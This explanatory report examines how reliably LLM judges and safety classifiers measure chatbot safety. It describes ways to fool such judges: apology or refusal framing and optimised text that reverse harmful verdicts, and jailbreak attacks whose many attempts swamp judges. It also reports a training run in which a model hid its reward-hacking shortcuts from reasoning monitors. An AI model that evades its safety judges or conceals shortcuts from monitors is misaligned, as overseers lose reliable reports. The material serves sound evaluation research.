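In *Chain of Risk* (Li, Hou and colleagues, 2026), three annotators each scored 80 outputs from reasoning models on each of 20 safety principles, from 1 (no concern) to 5 (severe). The two automated judges, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini Flash 3, agreed with the annotators at least as well as the annotators agreed with one another, as measured by correlation, the share of identical scores, and the share of identical safe/unsafe verdicts.

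When human scores are noisy, a judge can pass this test without being very accurate. The shares of identical scores and verdicts may also be high because many principles plainly did not apply to the outputs. For example, anyone would give a reply about tax fraud a 1 for child safety, environmental safety and most of the other principles. Most outputs in the full study had low scores, and if the 80 outputs were similar, much of the agreement was on principles like these. The 1,600 scores also come from only 80 outputs, so they contain much less information than scores from 1,600 separate outputs would.

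### Specialist advice

In *Limitations of the LLM-as-a-Judge Approach for Evaluating LLM Outputs*, Szymanski, Ziems and colleagues (2024) asked ten registered dietitians and ten clinical psychologists to choose between two answers to each of 25 questions in their own field, on subjects such as food allergies or depression. The psychologists had an average of 15 years' experience and the dietitians almost ten. An LLM judge agreed with the dietitians' overall preference 68% of the time and with the psychologists' 64% of the time.

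Choosing at random would give 50% agreement. If the experts and the judge each chose either answer about equally often, the two results correspond to kappas of only about 0.36 and 0.28. Part of the shortfall is noise in the experts' choices, since they would not always have agreed with one another either. The results also concern which answer is better overall, which is not necessarily the safer one. Szymanski and colleagues concluded that experts should remain involved in evaluation in specialist fields.

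Later results with clinicians have been more favourable. Reese and colleagues cite *MedHELM* (2025), a broad test of medical tasks in which a jury of three language models agreed with clinicians more closely than clinicians agreed with one another. Again, this standard is easy to meet if the clinicians' ratings were noisy.

Newer models probably account for part of the rise in agreement from about 0.28 with psychologists in 2024 to 0.75 in the psychosis study, but the raters and the questions also changed. It is much easier to judge whether a response suggests professional help than which of two replies a good therapist would prefer. To separate these causes, a study would need clinicians and trained annotators to answer the same questions about the same outputs, and old and new judges to score all of them.

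### Research on AI safety

AI companies increasingly use models to do research, including safety research, so they need to know whether a model can tell a promising project from a poor one. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested this with ten AI safety researchers who had six months to four years of experience. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 research proposals, three for each of 45 questions. Four researchers scored each proposal from 1 to 5, discussed their disagreements in pairs, and then revised their scores.

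The researchers often disagreed. Before discussion, their preferences between proposals for the same question matched those of other researchers 53% of the time. Discussion did not raise agreement across all preferences, which was 49% afterwards, but agreement was 68% among preferences that a researcher held with strong confidence after discussion. The test therefore uses only pairs where one researcher was strongly confident about both proposals and scored them at least two points apart. These 92 pairs are unusually clear cases, and each label comes from that one researcher.

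To estimate how well a person would match the expert labels, Baig and colleagues took a score for each proposal from researchers who had not discussed it with the researcher who gave the label. Choosing the proposal with the higher score matched the label 77% of the time. Agreement was 83% in the pairs where one other researcher had scored both proposals, but there were only 50 such pairs.

The best model, Claude Fable 5, matched 60% of the labels. The margin of error is about ten points either way, so it was clearly worse than the researchers and only just better than guessing. None of the other models was distinguishable from chance, including some of the best at general tasks. Fable 5 was the only model that improved on both forms of the test when given more time to reason. On the standard form, it rose from 48% at the lowest setting to 60% at the highest.

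Two biases explain part of the failure. The order of the proposals shifted the probabilities some models assigned by up to 25 percentage points. Models also overrated proposals that answered the original question well, although both they and the researchers had been told not to focus on this. Fable 5 was right on 69% of the 74 pairs whose proposals came from different questions. If its overall 60% comes from the same runs, it was right on only about a quarter of the 18 pairs that shared a question. When Baig and colleagues removed the question from the prompt, the models' accuracy on those 18 pairs rose by 17 percentage points.

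Newer models have not closed the gap. Sarah Wang reran the test in November 2026, in *GPT-6.2 Astra scores below chance on TASTE*, and found two other new models near chance. Guessing on 92 pairs would score between 40% and 60% in most runs, so a result slightly below 50% is no worse than one slightly above. Scores on many safety benchmarks rise with general capability, but so far scores on this one mostly have not. The labels record only which proposals these ten researchers preferred, and nobody has carried out the projects to see which were worth doing.

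A judge's prompt can also change its verdicts drastically. In *SoundnessBench* (2026), experts labelled machine-learning research proposals as sound or weak. With a standard prompt, the older open model Llama 3.3 70B accepted every sound proposal but rejected only 5.4% of the weak ones. A more aggressive prompt raised that share to 55.6%, but the model accepted only 74.4% of the sound proposals. Judging by the published scores, about three-quarters of the proposals were weak. The model therefore matched the experts' labels on roughly 30% of proposals with the first prompt and 61% with the second, while rejecting every proposal would have matched about 74%.

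## How the correlation between proxy and expert label fails

The correlation between a judge's scores and expert labels is measured for a particular judge, set of outputs and rubric. It can fall when the chatbot's answers change, when the judge's scores depend on wording instead of content, when several judges make the same mistakes, or when a company uses the scores to select outputs or train the chatbot. In all four cases the judge still produces plausible scores, so the company won't notice the problem unless it looks for it.

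### New kinds of output

A safety classifier learns which features of a text went with harm in its training examples. Those features may predict harm less well in text from another model, or from a model under attack, so the classifier may flag harmless text or miss harmful text. In *A Coin Flip for Safety*, Schwinn, Ladenburger and colleagues (2026) looked for this problem in tests of attacks on models' safeguards. They put 100 harmful requests from HarmBench to four open models with 1 to 32 billion parameters, using five methods that ranged from plain repetition of the request to automated searches for a prompt that works. People labelled 6,642 of the responses, and four specialised safety judges, including Llama Guard 3, also rated them.

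The judges did little better than guessing. Their average accuracy was 57% in one passage of the paper and 53% in another. Accuracy also depended on which model wrote the response. When the attacker just repeated the plain request, the HarmBench classifier was right on 45% of responses from Llama 3.1 8B and 58% of those from a 27-billion-parameter Gemma model. Moving the cut-off between safe and harmful would not have helped. For one judge, JailJudge, the chance that a harmful Llama response scored higher than a harmless one ranged from 0.48 to 0.64 depending on the attack, where 0.5 is guessing.

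These figures understate how well the judges would do in an ordinary test. Some attacks make up to 10,000 attempts per request, and nearly all of those attempts fail, so Schwinn and colleagues had another judge, StrongREJECT, score every response first. People labelled only the responses it flagged, which excluded most of the plain refusals, and those are easy to judge. For example, a judge that is right on all of 8,000 plain refusals but only 57% of 2,000 doubtful responses would be 91% accurate on the full set.

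Narrowing the range lowers a correlation in the same way. If *r* is the correlation in the full pool and *k* is the proxy's standard deviation after narrowing divided by its standard deviation before, then for roughly normal scores

correlation after narrowing = *rk* / √(1 − *r*² + *r*²*k*²)

A judge that correlates at 0.7 with expert labels across a whole pool would correlate at only 0.36 among the 7% of answers it scores highest. The near-chance result therefore applies to doubtful responses that another judge had already flagged. It does not show how many harmful responses StrongREJECT missed, because nobody read the responses it did not flag.

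The labels were not expert safety labels either. Schwinn and colleagues labelled 2,370 responses themselves, and paid annotators who had passed a ten-question quiz labelled the rest. A check of 90 of the paid annotators' labels found 95% agreement on whether a response was harmful. Both groups rated how far the model had complied, so instructions that would fail in practice still counted as harmful. A chemist might give very different ratings if asked how much the same instructions would help an attacker.

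The audit gives stronger evidence about false alarms. People judged only 1,437 of the 6,642 flagged responses harmful, or 22% (the paper swaps the percentages for harmful and harmless). Researchers usually count an attack as successful if a judge flags any of its attempts, so the chance of a false alarm grows with the number of attempts. Suppose a chatbot never gives a dangerous answer, and the invented judge flags 5% of its safe ones. An attacker who tried 100 times would have a 99.4% chance of getting at least one flag, which would make the chatbot look unsafe.

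Schwinn and colleagues correct a reported success rate by multiplying it by the judge's precision, the share of its flags that are right. In their leading example, the correction moved the attack that relies on huge numbers of attempts from the highest success rate to the lowest. They also recommend collecting several flagged responses to each request. At a precision of 22%, a single flag is probably a false alarm, but ten flagged responses would include at least one harmful one 92% of the time if the judge's errors were independent. Errors on responses to the same request probably aren't independent, so the real figure would be lower.

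Correcting for precision works only when false alarms are the main problem. Gao (2026), in *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?*, compared the HarmBench classifier and three small language models with the majority vote of three people on 596 responses. Gao's figures imply that the people found about 45% of the responses harmful. The same figures give the harmful share that each judge would have reported:

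| Judge | Recall (share of harmful responses caught) | Precision | Harmful share by the judge's count | After multiplying by precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench classifier | 0.97 | 0.84 | 53% | 44% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 0.65 | 0.81 | 36% | 29% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.17 | 0.94 | 8% | 8% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.06 | 0.89 | 3% | 3% |

The correction brings the classifier's figure close to the human one but moves the language models' figures further from it, because the language models mainly err by missing harm. Dividing by recall as well would correct every row, but measuring recall requires someone to label responses that the judge passed. Gao did not tune the judges' prompts, which may explain part of the low recall. Much stronger judges have matched annotators well on similar material.

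The same HarmBench classifier was right on 90% of Gao's responses and on about half of those in the other audit. Part of the gap comes from StrongREJECT's filter, and part may come from the responses, since HarmBench's developers assembled the 596 responses to validate their classifier.

Topic and language can matter as much as the source of the text. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues, 2026) compared six judges' ratings of the same answers in English and in five translations. For answers to requests involving violence, self-harm or crime, the chance-corrected agreement between a judge's safety verdicts in different languages was 0.37 to 0.80. For advice in regulated fields such as finance, and for automated decisions about people, it was only 0.09 to 0.58 for five of the judges. The sixth, GPT-4o Mini, had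 written the answers, and it gave all of them the same safety verdict in every language. Machine translation may have changed some meanings, and without human labels the study can't show which verdicts were right. But a company that had checked its judge only on violent requests in English would know little about how the judge rates financial advice in Hindi.

The direct remedy is to have experts label a random sample of the new outputs, with enough from each important topic and language. Schwinn and colleagues offer a cheaper alternative, a benchmark of the 41 requests on which the judges matched people best. The judges' average accuracy on these requests is 70%, but some of the improvement comes from selecting the requests after seeing the results. The benchmark also leaves out harms that are hard to judge, which Schwinn and colleagues suggest may include subtle propaganda.

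### Wording that moves the score

Chatbots usually apologise when they refuse a dangerous request, so in most training data an apology is a sign of a safe answer. A judge can score well on such data by checking for apologies, but it will then mark an answer as safe when the chatbot apologises and gives the dangerous information anyway.

*Safer or Luckier?* measured this in 11 judges from 2024 or earlier. In one test, each judge compared two copies of the same answer, one of which opened with an apology. The right verdict was a tie, but GPT-4 Turbo preferred the apologetic copy almost every time, which is the source of the paper's headline figure of 98%. The effect was much smaller when the judges compared answers from two different models. Adding an apology to one model's answers then changed its win rate by up to 15 percentage points, and swapping the order of the answers changed it by up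 to 29. Both shifts are large enough to reverse a close comparison. One judge, Command R, penalized apologies instead. Judges that agreed better with people were not reliably more resistant to such cues.

Gao added harmless framing to responses that the judges had correctly flagged, leaving the harmful text unchanged. The language models reversed 57 to 100% of their verdicts under at least one of four framings, and 39 to 88% when a single sentence of refusal was added at the start. The HarmBench classifier changed only 3.4% of its verdicts, but text optimised with access to its internal weights reversed 21 of 30. Two people read 80 of the responses whose verdicts had been reversed and, after settling their disagreements, judged all 80 to be harmful. In two cases the refusal sentence had also misled one of the readers, so a human and a judge made the same error.

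Correlation does not detect a constant bias. Suppose a new version of a chatbot opens every answer with an apology, and the judge raises every safety score by the same amount. The new version then looks safer, although the judge's correlation with clinicians stays the same.

More comparisons by the same judge cannot remove this bias. Xu, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?*, prove this for judges that choose between two answers. In the usual model, the chance that a judge prefers answer *a* to answer *b* depends on

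*θ*ₐ − *θ*ᵦ + *c*(*x*ₐ − *x*ᵦ)

Applied to safety, *θ* is the true safety of an answer, *x* is 1 if it contains an apology and 0 otherwise, and *c* is the judge's bonus for apologies. Adding any number *δ* to the *θ* of every apologetic answer and subtracting *δ* from *c* leaves the sum unchanged for every pair. The verdicts therefore fit equally well whether the judge overrates apologies or correctly rates apologetic answers as safer. A statistical correction has to assume how the feature relates to quality, usually that the two are unrelated. If apologetic answers really are safer on average, the correction removes that real difference from their scores.

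Xu and colleagues describe two solutions. The company can show the judge the same answer with and without the apology. *θ* is then the same in both, so any difference must come from *c*. Or it can use a few trusted labels to test whether a correction brings the scores closer to them. With at least ten such labels, no harmful correction passed their test in 6,000 trials. They studied the quality of factual answers, not safety, and the correction helped five cheap judges but not the most capable ones.

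A judge may agree with a company's rubric only because the rubric resembles the policy its developer trained it on. *Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not* (Alloula, Licini et al., 2026) gave 13 judges altered safety policies. One policy declared any mention of self-harm safe and any sexual content unsafe, and another declared every mention of a sensitive topic unsafe. On a multilingual set of prompts, the judges needed to change more than 15% of their verdicts to follow the new policies, but changed only about 5%. With no policy, they were about as accurate as with the standard one.

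The judges could follow instructions in other cases, and most made no mistakes when the policy declared only ball sports unsafe. When Alloula and colleagues replaced "safe" and "unsafe" with "class 1" and "class 2" and removed any mention of safety, the judges changed more than twice as many verdicts as before. These tests mostly concerned users' requests, but Alloula and colleagues report consistent results for responses. If the invented company's rubric counts a flat refusal as harmful because it leaves someone in crisis without help, a judge that has learned to treat refusals as safe may keep doing so. The company could easily try neutral class names, but it would still need clinicians' labels on refusals to see whether they had worked.

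*Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* (Weng, Feng and Xie, 2026) found judges more responsive to policy changes. Switching from a strict policy to a lenient one changed 32 to 71% of verdicts on AI agents' actions, almost always from unsafe to safe. The lenient policy relaxed the threshold for the same list of risks, whereas Alloula and colleagues moved whole topics between safe and unsafe, which probably conflicts more with a judge's training. Weng and colleagues checked the direction of the changes but not whether the right verdicts had changed.

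They also reworded the policy, and three annotators had to agree unanimously that each rewording kept the meaning. Moving the policy's exceptions to the front changed up to 9.1% of verdicts, beyond the share that changes when an identical prompt is rerun. A much larger judge, GPT-5.6 Sol, showed no such excess. A company could reduce this error by running its judge with several equivalent versions of the rubric and averaging the results, but averaging would not remove any bias that all the versions share.

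### Judges that make the same mistakes

Many researchers have several judges vote, hoping the judges' errors will cancel out. For example, *Safety Direction Adapter* (Han and Takahashi, 2026) labels its models' responses by majority vote of three judges. Voting helps only to the extent that the judges err on different outputs.

Yang, Hou and Yang (2026), in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, estimated how strongly errors are correlated across repeated votes by one judge. On a set of deliberately misleading comparisons, the error correlation was 0.94 to 0.97 for judges from the Qwen3 family and 0.66 to 0.71 for judges from the MiniMax family. By their formula, if a judge is right 80% of the time and the error correlation is 0.7, a majority of five votes is right 81% of the time, compared with 94% if the votes were independent. The formula predicted the juries' accuracy to within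 0.02, while predictions that assumed independence were typically off by 0.08 or 0.09.

In their most striking example, going from one vote to five raised the smallest judge's accuracy from 0.463 to 0.482. But that judge was wrong more often than right, so five independent votes would have lowered its accuracy to about 0.43. The example therefore shows that repeated votes hardly change the verdict, not that correlation prevented a gain. Juries with judges from different families did worse than they would have if their errors were independent. These data concern general answer quality, so the size of the correlation may differ for safety.

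Schwinn and colleagues found that safety judges from different developers also make correlated errors. They measured each judge's accuracy on the responses where the other three judges all contradicted the human label. Three of the four judges scored between 0.17 and 0.30 on these responses, compared with 0.51 to 0.59 overall. If their errors were independent, their accuracy would have stayed about the same. Wrong human labels would produce this pattern too, because good judges would all contradict a wrong label. If about 5% of the labels in the balanced set of 2,746 responses are wrong, as the check of hired labels suggests, there are about 137 wrong labels. These could account for at most about a seventh of the 971 responses in the final collection of hard cases.

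Agreement between judges is therefore a poor sign that they are right. Schwinn and colleagues measured it with

agreement score = 1 + *p* log₂ *p* + (1 − *p*) log₂(1 − *p*)

where *p* is the share of judges that call a response harmful. The score is 1 for a unanimous panel, 0 for an even split, and 0.19 when three judges out of four agree. On several harmful requests the average score was close to 1, yet the judges consistently contradicted the people. A low score can still tell a company which outputs to send to experts. It should send some unanimous ones as well, because those are where a shared mistake would go unnoticed.

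Choosing judges with opposite biases works better than choosing the largest ones. The best jury in *Safer or Luckier?* combined one judge that was robust to most cues with two others, one favoring the first answer in a comparison and the other favoring the second. This jury was much less sensitive to cues than its typical member, but apologies and answer order still affected its verdicts. Some errors seem to be specific to each judge. When Weng and colleagues reworded a policy, the judges changed their verdicts on mostly different cases, so a mixed jury should average out much of that noise. Voting would not remove a bias that all developers train into their judges, such as treating refusals as safe.

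### Selecting and training on the proxy

Suppose a company has its chatbot draft several answers to each message and sends the one that the judge scores as safest. If both the judge's score and the true safety are measured in standard deviations from their averages, the regression slope of true safety on the score is the correlation *r*. If the relation is linear, a draft that scores *z* standard deviations above average is, on average, only *r* × *z* standard deviations above average in true safety.

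If the invented judge's scores have a correlation of *r* = 0.66 with the expert label, the best of 100 drafts scores about 2.5 standard deviations above average, but its expected safety is only about 1.7 above. The company will overestimate the draft's safety if it takes the score at face value. Multiplying the score by *r* gives the right expectation, and choosing from more drafts still gives safer answers.

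Harm comes when selection finds outputs that the judge misreads. Imagine that one draft in 1,000 has some odd feature that makes the judge score it six standard deviations above average, although such drafts are no safer than others. This flaw lowers the judge's overall correlation only from 0.66 to 0.65, and a random sample of 200 labelled answers has an 82% chance of containing no such draft. The last column shows what happens to the true safety of the answers sent, again in standard deviations:

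| Drafts per message | Top score from a judge without the flaw | True safety of that draft | True safety if the judge has the flaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.54 | 1.02 | 1.01 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 1.66 | 1.50 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 2.14 | 0.79 |
| 10,000 | 3.85 | 2.54 | 0.00 |

With 10,000 drafts, an odd one will almost certainly be included and win, so the company might as well choose at random. The correlation has collapsed among the winning drafts, even though it hasn't changed over all drafts.

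Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton demonstrated this rise and fall in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). A reward model is a proxy that scores a language model's outputs during training. They used one large reward model in place of human raters, trained smaller ones to imitate it, and then optimised a language model to score well on the smaller ones. The large model's score rose at first, then fell, while the small models' scores kept rising. Larger proxies and more training data delayed the fall.

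Training on a proxy can do more damage than selecting with it, because training changes what the model writes and can make a rare flaw common. A case at Google illustrates this risk with a different proxy, the model's own written reasoning. Developers read that reasoning to check whether a model solved a task properly or took a shortcut that merely earns a high score. One training run put direct pressure on the reasoning, which could teach the model to stop mentioning its shortcuts.

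*Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (2026) quotes results from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). During training, words about shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning, while signs of shortcuts in its solutions rose by 26%. The share of shortcuts that went unmentioned rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. If the signs in the solutions track the number of shortcuts, the number of unmentioned shortcuts roughly quadrupled, while the number of mentioned ones fell by only about 10%. Counting words would have greatly exaggerated that decline.

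In a comparable run where the training process had no access to the reasoning, mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant. This suggests that training pressure on the reasoning caused the change in the original run, although that run was small and not part of any production model.

Attacks that optimise against a judge may have the same effect. Schwinn and colleagues tested one automated attack with and without feedback from a judge. On Llama 3.1 8B's responses, the probability that JailJudge ranked a harmful response above a harmless one was 0.64 without feedback and 0.48 with it. People also did not consistently rate responses from late in an attack as more harmful than early ones. One judge and one model are thin evidence, but the drop is in the direction that selection on a flawed proxy would produce.

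The safest remedy is not to train on the measurement. A company that trains its chatbot on one judge's scores can evaluate it with another judge, but this fails to the extent that the judges share errors. A better test is to have clinicians label the answers the chatbot gives after training, because the exploited flaw was still rare in its earlier answers.

### Checks that detect drift

A company can look for some of these faults without experts. It can have the judge score answers with and without an apology, or apply two versions of the same rubric, and count how many verdicts change. Weng and colleagues propose a "Judge Card" that lists these results with the judge's exact version, its settings and the date of the audit. The ranking of the judges changed under a second policy, so the company should run the tests with its own rubric.

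The company also needs to check the correlation again when it replaces the judge, because a new judge can score the same answers differently. Yang and colleagues compared neighbouring sizes or releases within two families of judges. Only two of the 18 comparisons showed a clear gain in accuracy, and both were between the two smallest models. A newer judge may therefore be no more accurate, and its errors may differ from those the company has corrected for. The expert labels remain valid because the answers haven't changed, so the company can have the new judge score the 200 answers that clinicians have already rated and recalculate its correlation and average error at almost no cost.

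A new version of the chatbot needs new expert labels, drawn at random from all its answers so that they include some the judge passed. The average error is the first thing to compare, because a small sample measures it better than it measures a correlation. The table gives the approximate changes that the invented company could distinguish from chance, if it already has 200 labels on the old version:

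| New labels | Change in average error | Fall in the observed correlation from 0.42 |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.9 points out of 10 | to about 0.17 |
| 200 | 0.6 points out of 10 | to about 0.26 |

Even with 200 new labels, the company could miss a one-third drop in the judge's correlation. Averaging two or three clinicians' ratings per answer would make the test more sensitive. At the price Weilnhammer and colleagues paid, one rating for each of 200 answers would cost about $820 per version, and three ratings for each would cost about $2,500.
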